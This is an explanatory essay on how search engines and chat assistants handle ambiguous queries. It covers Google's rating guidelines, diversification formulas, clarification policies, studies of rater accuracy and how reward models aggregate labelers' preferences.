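Even when a medical or scientific query has a clear meaning, a page that matches it may not rate highly. Nearly everyone who enters [symptoms of dehydration] wants the same thing, but a page on that subject can't get Highly Meets unless it is accurate and trustworthy and reflects well-established medical consensus. Google describes one page for this query as on topic but unhelpful, because it shows no sign of medical expertise and could mislead or harm people. A page from an authoritative medical website is very helpful for the same query. The standard is higher than for most subjects because health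 is one of the topics Google calls "Your Money or Your Life," where bad information could seriously damage someone's health, finances or safety.

All informational results must be accurate, even when many people would like a different answer. For [who is hitler's daughter], a blog post naming Angela Merkel fails, even though it addresses exactly what the user asked. Google suggests that a better result might confirm that Hitler had no children. For [mentos and coke death], a page that debunks the rumor gets Highly Meets. A rater who considered only how many people would enjoy each page might well have reversed these ratings.

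Two exceptions give more weight to what the user wants. Medical and scientific pages don't have to follow the consensus if the user is clearly seeking an alternative viewpoint. And a site that would normally fail for very low quality, such as a scam, gets Fully Meets if the query clearly asks for that site. Google's reason is that "people are allowed to search for any website."

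## Why is ambiguity easier for a page of results than for a single answer?

A search engine can respond to [mercury] without deciding what it means. It can list a page about the planet, then one about the metal, then Mercury Insurance's website, and users can skip the results they don't want. A chat assistant usually writes one answer, so it has to handle the ambiguity within that answer or ask the user which meaning they intended. Research on search engines gives a way to work out how much this difference matters.

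### Expected relevance

Takehi, Diaz and Sakai (2025), in *Diversification as Risk Minimization*, give the usual formula for how relevant a result is to an ambiguous query:

rel(d | q) = Σ P(c | q) × rel(d | q, c)

Here q is the query, d is a document such as a web page, and c is an intent, or one thing that users might want. Intents can differ in how they interpret the query or in the goal behind it. P(c | q) is the probability that someone who enters q has intent c, and rel(d | q, c) is the document's relevance to that person. The formula multiplies these two numbers for each intent, and the sign Σ means that the products are added up. The total is the document's expected relevance to a random user who entered the query. The formula assumes that each user has only one intent, so the probabilities add up to 1.

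Suppose 60% of the people who enter [mercury] want the planet, 30% want the metal and 10% want the insurer. A perfect page about the planet has a relevance of 1 to the first group and 0 to everyone else, so its expected relevance is 0.6. A perfect page about the metal gets 0.3. A mediocre planet page, with a relevance of 0.55 to people who want the planet, gets 0.33, so sorting by expected relevance puts it above the best page about the metal. Decent planet pages could easily fill the first page of results, and 40% of users would then find nothing they wanted. Google's 2012 ratings worked much like this formula, but the current Needs Met scale mostly ignores how likely a meaning is once it counts as reasonable.

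One-sided rankings do occur in practice. MacAvaney, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *IntenT5*, ran the query [penguins] through a ranking system built on a language model. The top five results were all about the bird, and the first result about the Pittsburgh Penguins, an ice hockey team, came 158th. The system wasn't explicitly averaging over intents, but models of this kind tend to score text by a word's predominant sense, which is just as bad for someone looking for the hockey team. When the researchers added a step that guesses possible intents and balances the results, three of the top five were about hockey. This example makes the method look better than it was overall, because it had trouble improving on ordinary rankings for ambiguous queries.

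A search engine can estimate the probabilities in the formula from its logs. *Efficient Diversification of Web Search Results* (Capannini, Perego and colleagues, 2011) does this by looking at how users narrow a query. If people who enter [leopard] often go on to enter [leopard mac os x], [leopard tank] or [leopard pictures], the relative frequencies of the longer queries suggest how common each meaning is. This method probably undercounts meanings that the engine already serves well, since users who want those meanings have less reason to search again.

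### Filling a page

*Diversifying Search Results* (Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2009) explains the problem with giving each meaning a share of the page equal to its share of users. If 60% of the people who enter [flash] want the Adobe Flash player, a proportional page of ten results would include six about it, but once users have the official Adobe site, the other five add very little.

Agrawal and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, instead looked for the set of results most likely to give a random user at least one useful page. If S is the set and V(d | q, c) is the probability that document d satisfies a user with intent c, the quantity to maximize is:

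P(S | q) = Σ P(c | q) × [1 − Π (1 − V(d | q, c))]

The symbol Π means multiply across all the documents in S. The product is the probability that every result fails a user with intent c, so 1 minus the product is the probability that at least one succeeds. Suppose two pages about the planet each have a 50% chance of satisfying a user who is looking for the planet. The first page satisfies half of these users, but the second adds only another quarter, because the first has already satisfied half of the people the second would satisfy.

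Finding the best set of documents is hard in general, so Agrawal and colleagues fill the results page one place at a time, each time adding the document that satisfies the most users not yet satisfied. In their example, 70% of users have one intent and 30% have another. The best document for the common intent satisfies half of the users who have it, the next two satisfy 20% and 15%, and the rest satisfy 5% each. Three documents serve the rarer intent, and each satisfies a third of the users who have it.

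The best page for the common intent comes first, satisfying 0.7 × 0.5, or 35% of all users. Another 35% have the same intent but are still unsatisfied. The next page for them would satisfy a fifth of that group, or 7% of all users, but a page for the rarer intent would satisfy about 10%, so it comes second. The second-best page for the common intent comes third, and the other two pages for the rarer intent complete the top five. The rarer intent gets three of the five places because the common one soon runs out of good pages. By the formula, this selection satisfies about 63% of users, compared with 49% for the five best pages for the common intent.

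Another of their examples is closer to the problem of writing a chat answer. Users split evenly between two intents. A general page satisfies 80% of each group. Two specialist pages, one for each intent, satisfy everyone in their own group and nobody in the other. If there is room for only one page, the general page is best, because it satisfies 80% of users and a specialist page satisfies only 50%. If there is room for two, the specialists are best, because together they satisfy everyone, while the general page and one specialist satisfy 90%.

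### Scoring a page for several intents

Agrawal and colleagues also proposed measures for scoring a whole ranking when users have different intents. One of these, NDCG-IA, adapts the standard measure normalized discounted cumulative gain. The evaluator starts with one intent and gives a grade of 0 to every result that doesn't serve it. Each grade r is worth 2^r − 1 points, so a 2 is worth 3 points and a 4 is worth 15. The evaluator then divides each result's points by the base-2 logarithm of 1 plus its position, so a result in third place counts half as much as the same result in first. The evaluator adds these up and divides by the total for the best possible order to get a score between 0 and 1 for that intent. Finally, the evaluator averages the scores for all the intents, weighted by their probabilities.

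The five results in the example above earn 22.5 of a possible 30.42 points for the common intent, a score of 0.74. For the rarer intent they earn 6.87 of 10.39 points, or 0.66. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.66, or about 0.72.

To test their algorithm, Agrawal and colleagues had seven paid workers judge the results for each of 200 queries. The algorithm beat a commercial search engine on NDCG-IA, but only by half a point to about two points out of 100. They didn't ask people which of two pages they preferred, because such comparisons are noisy and need large samples. The test therefore shows that the algorithm does better on a measure designed to reward diversity, which is weaker than evidence that users prefer its results.

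### What averages do to rare intents

Takehi and colleagues argue that measures of this type do little for people with rare intents. They prove that for simple measures, such as the average relevance of the results, taking intents into account makes no difference. Averaging each document's relevance over the intents and then averaging over the documents gives the same result as averaging in the opposite order. The ranking that maximizes the intent-aware version therefore still puts every decent page about the planet above the pages about the metal.

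The proof doesn't cover NDCG-IA, but Takehi and colleagues show NDCG-IA can have the same problem. In their example, 51% of users have one intent and 49% have the other, with two perfect documents for each. With room for only two results, NDCG-IA is higher if both serve the 51%, which leaves the other users without a relevant result.

Their alternative, VRisk, adapts a method from finance for measuring the risk of heavy losses. For each intent, the loss is how far the ranking falls short of the best possible ranking for that intent. VRisk averages this loss over only the worst-served users, such as the worst-served 10%. Expanding the group to include everyone gives the ordinary average loss, while shrinking it toward zero leaves only the worst-served intent. Takehi and colleagues reject that extreme because an engine would have to sacrifice quality to serve an intent with a 0.0001% chance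 of occurring.

In the [mercury] example, the better page depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the page has room for three results and each meaning has plenty of perfect ones. If all three results are about the planet, people who want the planet lose nothing and the other 40% lose everything, so the average loss is 0.4. If each meaning gets one result, everyone loses two thirds, because only one of the three results is relevant to them. The planet-only page has the lower average loss, but for the worst-served 10% the loss is 1 on that page and 0.67 on the mixed one. VRisk therefore favors the mixed page.

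This calculation counts a user's third page about the planet as much as the first. If users need only one good result, as Agrawal and colleagues assumed, the mixed page scores higher even on average, because it satisfies everyone and the other satisfies only 60% of them. So much of the problem with averages comes from giving repeated results full credit. Takehi and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. Older diversification methods protected rare intents fairly well when combined with expected reciprocal rank, a measure that gives a good result less credit when an earlier one has probably satisfied the user.

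Takehi and colleagues built an algorithm that fills each place with the document that most reduces VRisk. They tested it on 95 queries from a Japanese search dataset, 50 from an American one, and film ratings from 42,902 people. For the film ratings, they treated each person as a query and each genre as an intent. The queries and people had six to eight intents on average. With ten results and a focus on the worst-served 10%, the algorithm usually cut the loss by 20–40% compared with sorting by expected relevance, while average performance fell by at most about 10%. The best case was the Japanese dataset with 25 results, where the loss fell by 33% and average performance by only 2%. Older diversification methods were mostly no better for the worst-served users than sorting by expected relevance, and sometimes worse.

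The algorithm was designed to reduce VRisk, so its good VRisk results are unsurprising. The experiments also used existing relevance judgments and ratings, so nobody searched with the new rankings. The small drop in average performance is more informative, as is a test in which the researchers added random errors to the intent probabilities. Their algorithm still had the lowest VRisk, and with the largest errors it also had the best average performance. That is useful when the probabilities are rough guesses, as raters' estimates are. The method still needs an initial estimate, and someone has to decide how much average quality to give up for the worst-served users.

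### One answer instead of a page

Now suppose that any user who gets one good result for their meaning of [mercury] is fully satisfied. If the page has room for three results, three about the planet satisfy 60% of users, while one for each of the three meanings satisfies all of them. The search engine doesn't have to identify which meaning each user wants, or even estimate the probabilities accurately, as long as it includes the right three meanings.

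A chat assistant asked about Mercury has three imperfect options. It can answer about the planet, which has an expected value of 0.6. It can cover all three meanings in one answer, which is longer and gives less detail on each. If every user finds this answer 70% as good as one written for them, its value is 0.7. Or it can ask which Mercury the user means and then give a perfect answer. If the delay and effort reduce the value to the user by c, asking is worth 1 − c.

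Asking beats picking when 1 − c is greater than 0.6, which means c is below 0.4. It beats covering when c is below 0.3. The assistant should therefore ask when c is below 0.3 and otherwise cover all three meanings. More generally, if p is the probability of the likeliest meaning and v is the value of a covering answer, asking is best when c is less than 1 minus the larger of p and v. The table shows how this limit changes with other invented numbers.

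| Situation | Value of picking | Value of covering | Asking wins if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| One meaning has a probability of 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| The meanings are easy to cover briefly | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ten equally likely meanings, hard to cover | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| One meaning has a probability of 0.95, but a wrong guess has a value of −5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
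| The user can correct a wrong guess at a cost of 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.7 | 0.16 |

The fifth row might describe a question about two medicines with similar names. A guess is right 95% of the time, but the rare mistakes are bad enough to make asking worthwhile even when it is much more inconvenient. In the last row, a user who gets the planet can reply that they meant the metal. Guessing now looks much better, because asking inconveniences everyone, while guessing inconveniences only the 40% who have to correct a wrong answer. But this works only if users notice the mistake. Someone who wanted the metal will spot an answer about the planet at once, but someone who asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won may not realize that the number is for the men's team only.

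The assistant could also cover only some of the meanings. If an answer about just the planet and the metal is 85% as good as a dedicated one, its average value is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. That is better than covering all three, although people who want the insurer get nothing. Adding the insurer to a page of results barely affects other users, who can scroll past it, whereas each meaning added to a single answer makes it longer for everyone else.

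The Louisville question comes from Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, who trained an assistant to make this choice. They scored each conversation by the accuracy of the final answer, minus a penalty for each clarifying question and each word of the answer. Asking a question, or adding words to cover several meanings, is therefore worthwhile only when the gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty. Models given only written instructions failed to adapt when the penalties changed. After training on conversations with a simulated user, the assistant did adapt, even to penalties it hadn't seen. But Berant and colleagues treated all meanings as equally likely, so the training gave their assistant no reason to learn that a common meaning is a safer guess.

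*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much accuracy a single guess loses. It tested six language models on 1,832 questions that people had typed into Google, more than half of them ambiguous. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an answer that was right for at least one meaning 75.6% of the time, but right for one particular meaning, chosen at random, only 59.1% of the time. The gap is probably smaller for real users, because a random choice gives rare meanings as much weight as common ones. Replacing ambiguous questions with clear versions raised Gemini's accuracy to 68.7%, but a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, improved only from 33.1% to 33.7%. A clarifying question helps little if the assistant can't answer the clarified version correctly.

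The models rarely asked for clarification by default. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) also reports that language models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

### Finding and answering several readings

An assistant must find a question's different readings before it can cover them, and even deciding how many there are is difficult. Baan and colleagues counted an average of three readings per ambiguous question in their data, while *Knowing but Not Showing* reports about 4.3 for a sample of questions from the same dataset. Berant and colleagues discarded questions whose listed readings seemed implausible, and the remaining questions averaged about 2.8 readings.

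*Agentic Verification for Ambiguous Query Disambiguation* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes VERDICT, a system that looks for a query's possible meanings in a collection of documents. For example, [what is hp] could refer to Hewlett-Packard, horsepower or Harry Potter. Earlier systems asked a language model to list the possible meanings from memory, searched for documents on each, and then removed the meanings that the documents didn't support. With a company's internal files, they would waste time searching for Harry Potter.

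VERDICT searches first, using a looser version of the question, and retrieves 20 passages. A language model reads each passage separately and writes a specific interpretation of the question with its answer, or rejects the passage if it doesn't contain an answer. For example, a passage listing HP's products is relevant but doesn't say what HP is, so the model should reject it. VERDICT then groups similar interpretations and keeps the most typical one from each group.

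Lee and colleagues tested VERDICT on 948 ambiguous questions, with Wikipedia as the collection. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 93% of VERDICT's readings had a passage that supported an answer, compared with 72% for an earlier system that listed readings first and checked them afterward, and 51% for that system without the check. But VERDICT found only 37% of the readings that human annotators had listed, while the unchecked list contained 45%. Checking against documents removes readings that can't be answered from them, but also some that users might have had in mind.

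Once an assistant has several readings, it can list a short answer for each. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to write such lists, so that a single response is a little like a page of results. They rewarded the model for covering all the valid answers to an ambiguous question and penalized it for inventing extra readings of a clear one. A list can also handle readings that don't fit into one combined answer. If someone asks a film database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and each reading needs a different query.

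Saparina and Lapata limit the list to five readings and suggest that a clarifying question may be better when there are more. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) uses a similar rule for the model responses in its training data. With two or three readings, the assistant answers each briefly and asks which one the user meant. With four to eight, it lists the options without answering them, and with more than eight it asks an open question. The exact cutoffs are conventions, but the pattern matches the calculation above, where covering the readings becomes less valuable as their number grows.

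These rules depend on the number of readings, regardless of how common each one is. If 95% of users mean the same thing, an assistant that answers three readings equally makes nearly everyone read two answers they don't need. VERDICT doesn't estimate these shares either. After finding both Hewlett-Packard and horsepower in a company's files, it couldn't determine which an assistant should put first, or whether horsepower was worth mentioning.

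## How well can raters tell what users meant?

A system like VERDICT can list a query's meanings, but someone still has to judge how many people want each one. Google gives that job to raters. Testing how well they do it requires knowing what searchers wanted, which is hard to find out, so many studies check only whether raters agree with one another. But raters can agree and still be wrong, for example if two of them take [mercury] to mean the planet when the searcher wanted to pay a Mercury Insurance bill.

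### Agreement and correctness

Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability and validity of query intent assessments*, measured both. They gave 11 academic scientists and PhD students a browser plugin that recorded their Google queries. From time to time, these searchers classified queries they had entered in the previous 48 hours, 605 in all. Four members of the research team then classified the same queries as outside assessors, with at least two assessors for each query.

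The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two people give the same answer, and p_e is how often they would do so by chance. If two people would match 50% of the time by chance but actually match 75% of the time, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows the averages that Verberne and colleagues found.

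| What people classified | Kappa between assessors | Kappa between assessor and searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, from 17 categories | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| How much location matters | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Kind of result wanted, such as text, image or video | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| How much time matters | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| How much the source's authority matters | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Whether the user wants information, a particular site or a transaction | 0.29 | 0.09 |
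| How specific the results should be | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Assessors agreed moderately well with each other on four of the seven points, but with the searchers on only two. They did worst on time sensitivity, where they had similar ideas about which queries needed recent results but the searchers mostly didn't share them. The wording of the queries gave little help. Of the 90 queries that searchers marked as highly time-sensitive, only two contained a word related to time. Searchers wanted images for 33 queries, including [photosynthesis], and none of these contained a word like "picture."

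Topic is the closest of the seven to what Google calls an interpretation, and assessors did relatively well on it. They were much worse at judging what the user wanted to do, which is closer to intent. But the topic categories were broad, so an assessor could file [mercury] under science and be right whether the searcher meant the planet or the metal. The study was also small, and its assessors were researchers who didn't have Google's manual or training.

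People seem to classify intents more consistently when they know the searcher's situation. For *Why People Search for Images using Web Search Engines* (2017), three graduate students sorted 211 search scenarios from a survey into categories such as learning and entertainment. At least two of them agreed on 203, and their kappa was 0.67. The categories differ from those of Verberne and colleagues, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that raters struggle largely because a query alone reveals so little.

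### Being wrong about a person but right about the group

Even an ideal rater would often be wrong about individuals. Suppose again that 60% of the people who enter [mercury] want the planet, 30% the metal and 10% the insurer. A rater who knows this and always names the most likely meaning is right for 60% of searchers. Two such raters always agree, so their agreement is 40 points higher than their accuracy, although neither has misjudged the odds. Two searchers picked at random would mean the same thing only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²).

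Google asks raters to estimate roughly what share of users intend each meaning, not what one person meant. A study that compares raters with individual searchers is therefore a harder test than Google's, and some of the gap in the table may reflect real differences between searchers rather than bad judgment. This explanation is weaker for rare queries. If only a handful of people ever enter a long query about a programming error, a rater who misunderstands them will get the shares wrong too.

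### Can searchers say what they wanted?

All of this assumes that searchers' own reports are correct. Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012), in *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*, found reasons to doubt this. They had two crowd workers classify each of 49,919 queries from T-Online, a German search portal, as navigational (the user wants a particular website), transactional, commercial, local or, if none of these applied, informational. They then put a survey on the portal's results pages, asking people who had just entered one of these queries what they were looking for, and got 549 responses.

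The workers' classification matched the searcher's exactly for only 11% of the queries. Searchers described 35% of their queries as navigational, while the workers put the share at 68% to 80%, depending on how one counts the queries the two workers disagreed on.

However, many of the searchers' answers made little sense. Some people evidently answered about their searches in general. Others had typed a web address, such as facebook.com, but said they had no specific site in mind. Even when the researchers ignored the free-text answers, only 260 of the 549 responses looked plausible. Among those, searchers called 56% of the queries navigational and the workers 63%, which is much closer. Some of this improvement was inevitable because the researchers judged plausibility partly from the words of the query, which were all the workers had seen.

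Lewandowski and colleagues suggest asking several people about each query and treating the share of votes for each meaning as its probability. This is risky if each person votes for the most likely meaning. If 60% of users mean the planet, ten well-informed raters would all vote for it, and the estimate would be 100%. To get useful shares, one would have to ask each rater to estimate them directly, or hope that the raters differ in the same ways as the users.

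### When people mean the same thing

Knowing what a person meant may not be enough to predict which results they will like. For *Potential for Personalization*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010) had Microsoft employees rate at least 40 search results per query by how relevant they personally found them. Some queries came from the employees' own recent searches, but most came from a list, so that several people would rate the same results. The researchers collected 699 sets of ratings for 119 different queries.

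For [cancer], people's goals ranged from information on treatments to the sign of the zodiac. More surprisingly, people who described the same goal also disagreed in their ratings. Three participants said they wanted information about Microsoft, the company. All three gave the same rating to only one result, the company's homepage. Of the 40 results, 26 were relevant to at least one of the three, but two or more ratings agreed on only six of those 26.

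These people were rating for themselves, so the study shows a limit on any rating meant for everybody, but doesn't test how well outsiders guess. *Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search* (2007), a smaller study of 15 people by the same researchers, found that participants who rated results for the same query agreed 56% of the time. On a standard measure of ranking quality, the best single order of results for a group scored 23% higher than the search engine's order, and the best order for each individual scored 38% higher. Even someone who knew every participant's ratings would have fallen about 11% short of the individual orders if they had to give everyone the same page.

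### Google's test of its own raters

*Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) is the most relevant test for Google's raters, because it used the company's paid assessors and a task much like their usual side-by-side comparisons. Mease worked at Google and Chouldechova at Stanford. Over 19 weeks, American assessors contributed 23,530 queries from their own search histories. The researchers then showed two sets of ten results for a query to its owner and five other assessors, without telling anyone whose query it was.

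In five experiments, the researchers deliberately made one set worse, for example by replacing good results with ones from further down Google's ranking. They scored a preference for the better set as +1, no preference as 0 and a preference for the worse set as −1. Owners averaged higher in all five experiments, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. The table shows how many assessments of each kind the researchers would have needed to establish that the better set was better.

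| How the worse set differed | Owners needed | Non-owners needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine results came from much further down the ranking | 19 | 24 |
| Two high results swapped places with two lower ones | 191 | 322 |
| Two lower results moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| One lower result moved up to fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| The search left out the query's third word | 24 | 43 |

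The last row is probably the most informative about meaning. The researchers took queries of five or more words, such as [Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty], and removed the third word before searching. Only a query's owner knows whether the missing word mattered. Non-owners, who had to guess, chose the worse results more often, and Google would have needed nearly twice as many non-owners as owners.

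Besides knowing what they meant, owners usually know more about the subject, and in three of the experiments the better set was Google's original top ten, which they might have remembered. The researchers built the experiments in the first and fourth rows to avoid this problem, and the difference was significant only in the first row. But the contributed queries had about half the usual rate of spelling errors. If messy queries are harder for outsiders to understand, the study understates the owners' advantage.

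Non-owners still preferred the better set on average in all five experiments. That supports Google's practice of pooling many ratings, as long as raters' errors are mostly random. Pooling doesn't help when raters share a mistake. If they all think the insurer is an unlikely meaning of [mercury], its homepage will score too low no matter how many of them Google asks.

In the sixth experiment, ordinary assessors may have collectively misread what users wanted. The experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Ordinary assessors had judged the change fairly negatively, but measurements of live traffic were much more neutral, and the owners' ratings were also close to neutral. Such a misreading would explain these results, but a single example whose details are secret proves little.

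Raters can also make the same mistakes because they lack expertise. *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (Kinney, Huffman and Zhai, 2008) compared generalist raters with experts on programming and biomedical queries. According to Chouldechova and Mease's summary, the generalists seemed to pay too much attention to whether a page prominently featured the query's words. The generalists became more accurate when experts told them what the user was looking for.

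### Language models as raters

Microsoft's Bing has used language models for most of its relevance ratings since late 2022, alongside expert human raters. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company checks these ratings. Bing collects judgments from people at or near the time of their own searches. They are mostly staff and contractors doing their normal work, along with some members of the public. Each searcher marks results as good, neutral or bad. This gave the researchers about 2.5 million pairs of results for which they knew the searcher's preference.

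The researchers compared four kinds of rater on these pairs. Bing's best-trained crowd workers were 19% more accurate than ordinary crowd workers, its employees 24% and OpenAI's GPT-4 28%. GPT-4 also cost a twentieth as much as the ordinary workers. The accuracy percentages are relative, so they don't show how often any of the four was right. The researchers had chosen GPT-4's instructions because they produced ratings that matched searchers' judgments well, which makes its narrow lead over employees less impressive.

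A bigger problem for ambiguous queries is that the test data included descriptions of what the searchers needed. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the labels would be less accurate without them. A rater who reads that the person entering [mercury] wants to pay an insurance bill doesn't have to guess what the query means. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can judge whether a page meets a known need, but much weaker evidence that it can work out the need from a query.

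The researchers also ran a public test on 3,000 pairs of queries and documents from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The model's agreement with expert assessors depended heavily on its instructions. Across 32 versions of them, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64, and rewording the best version without changing its meaning gave values from 0.50 to 0.72. Telling the model that it was a "search quality rater," Google's term, slightly lowered agreement on average. Asking it to imagine five raters and averaging their scores lowered agreement more, so simulated raters are a poor substitute for a varied group of real ones.

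Current models are several generations newer than GPT-4 and much better at most tasks. They surely judge pages better too, but they still see only the query. Their estimates of how many users mean each interpretation may also be skewed, because models learn from text, and people write far more about the planet Mercury than about paying a bill to Mercury Insurance.

More recent work on chat also measures agreement without measuring correctness. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) used a language model to classify what people wanted from their first session with an assistant. Two research assistants independently classified 1,600 of the sessions and settled their disagreements, with a third reviewer where necessary. The model matched the final human label 83.9% of the time, and the two research assistants had a kappa of 0.84. Most of the mismatches involved opening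 messages that were brief, ambiguous or had several purposes. Asking the users would have helped most in those cases, but the study compared the model's labels only with those of other outsiders.

### Do clicks reveal the shares?

Clicks come from the people who entered the query, so outsiders don't have to guess what they meant. For common queries, a search engine can count how many users choose pages about each meaning. In the T-Online data, clicks identified navigational intent well. Among queries where at least 90% of clicks went to the first result, both crowd workers had labeled 81% navigational, and neither had labeled 5% that way. Clicks on ads were a weaker sign of commercial intent. Even among queries where ads drew about 60% of clicks, both workers had labeled only 52% commercial.

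Nayak mentioned in court that rare queries get too few clicks, and this problem affects a large share of searches. Lewandowski and colleagues required at least 100 clicks per query over 19 months, and that requirement alone eliminated half of their queries.

A result's position also distorts its click count. Teevan and colleagues compared their participants' ratings with the clicks on 2.4 million searches from one week in 2007. The top two results got far more clicks than their ratings justified, and the ninth and tenth got fewer. If Mercury Insurance's website appears ninth for [mercury], its clicks will understate its popularity, and a search engine that relies on clicks may keep it ninth. Users also looked more alike in their clicks than in their ratings.

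Users' clicks can vary even when they mean the same thing by a query. Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008), in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize*, found that queries with more varied clicks also tended to get more varied ratings, but that result quality and the type of task affected clicks too. Someone researching a planet might open five pages to read widely, or because the first four were unhelpful.

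For popular queries with several meanings that rank well in the results, logs are probably a better guide than raters' intuitions to the share of users who intend each meaning. Raters are more useful for rare queries, new meanings and pages that the engine ranks low. A direct test would ask many people who entered the same query what they meant, then compare the true shares with estimates from raters and from clicks. The T-Online survey had most of what this test needs, but only 75 of its queries came up more than once.

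### Working conditions

*The labor of search engine evaluation* (Meisner, Duffy and Ziewitz, 2022) describes search quality raters as contingent workers, who lack secure, permanent jobs. Bing's figures suggest that how a company organizes this work affects accuracy. Bing recruited and trained its more accurate crowd workers for the task and supervised them closely, while its general pool had quality checks but minimal training. The more accurate workers also cost five times as much. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of selecting better people.

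Time probably matters more for ambiguous queries than for clear ones. A rater can judge a page about [walmart] quickly, but must do some research to discover that [verbena] is also a restaurant in Austin. A rater in a hurry is likely to settle for the first meaning they think of. Lewandowski and colleagues recommend letting raters ask questions while they work and including trick questions to catch careless answers.

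Neither qualifying tests nor agreement checks establish that a rater can tell what users meant. Google's test on its guidelines can show that a rater knows the rules for a reasonable minor interpretation, but not that the rater can recognize one. In the traditional system that Thomas and colleagues describe, trusted workers label a set of examples by following the guidelines, and the company checks everyone else's labels against theirs. This catches carelessness and cheating, but it also rewards raters for matching the trusted workers, who may be wrong about what users meant. For example, if a trusted worker labeling results for [verbena] in Austin thought only of the plant, a rater who gave the restaurant a high score would count as less accurate than one who had never heard of it.

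## What happens to ambiguity when raters compare two chat answers?

A labeler who compares two chat answers has to decide what the prompt means, as a search rater does with a query, but the preference label records only which answer the labeler picked. Suppose one answer to "Tell me about Mercury" is entirely about the planet, and the other covers both the planet and the metal. The labeler settles on a meaning, perhaps without noticing that there was another, and picks the answer that better serves someone who meant that. The dataset doesn't include the meaning the labeler settled on or how close the choice between the answers was.

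Google's Needs Met ratings don't record which interpretation the rater had in mind either. But raters score each search result separately, so a page about mercury the metal can get a good rating without outscoring the page about the planet. In a comparison, one answer has to lose unless the labeler can record a tie.

### From picks to scores

Reward models commonly learn from these picks through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns wins and losses into scores. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, use it to rank whole chat models by users' votes. For two answers X and Y, the formula is:

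P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_X − r_Y))

P(X beats Y) is the probability that a labeler picks X, r_X and r_Y are the scores of the two answers, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and the labeler is more likely to pick X the further its score is above Y's. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

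Training adjusts the scores until they make the recorded picks as probable as possible. If many labelers compare just these two answers, the best fit is the difference at which the formula gives the share of wins that X actually had. Writing p for that share and ln for the natural logarithm, the difference is:

r_X − r_Y = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose 60% of labelers read a prompt as A and 40% read it as B. Answer X is perfect for A and useless for B, while answer Y covers both fairly well.

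| Answer | Value to A-readers | Value to B-readers | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40% |

Every A-reader picks X, because 1 is more than 0.8, and every B-reader picks Y. X therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, and its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training an assistant on these scores pushes it toward X, although Y is better on average.

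Many developers first reduce several labels to a majority vote, which hides even the 60/40 split. With a large panel, X wins. With three labelers drawn at random, X wins about 65% of the time and the other answer wins the rest, but the dataset records only the winner.

The difference of 0.41 is also hard to interpret, because a clear prompt could produce the same number if everyone slightly preferred X but picked Y by mistake 40% of the time. If labelers had written down how they read the prompt, the developer would have seen that all the votes for X came from one group and all the votes for Y from the other.

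Asking labelers how much better the chosen answer was would also have helped. A-readers lose only 0.2 if they get Y, while B-readers lose 0.8 if they get X. If "slightly better" counts as one point and "much better" as two, X receives 0.6 points per labeler and Y receives 0.8. Scoring each answer separately would give the averages directly, if labelers used the scale the same way.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

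*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general theory of this problem. It calls anything that affects people's labels but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". This includes how a labeler reads the prompt, who the labeler is, and what standard they apply. In the paper's main example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students. The majority would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. This helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students a great deal.

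The theory's central result is that Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count if labelers compare every pair equally often. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot, is its average chance of beating the other answers.

With only two answers, this is majority rule. With more, the ranking of X and Y can depend on a third answer. Suppose the developer adds Z, a mediocre answer about B, worth 0 to A-readers and 0.5 to B-readers. X beats Z 60% of the time, so X's average stays at 60%. Y beats Z every time, because both groups prefer Y, so Y's average rises from 40% to 70%. Y now gets the top score, although no reader's preference between X and Y has changed. Real reward models generalize across prompts, so they won't follow the theorem exactly. But the developer's choice of which answers to compare can still matter.

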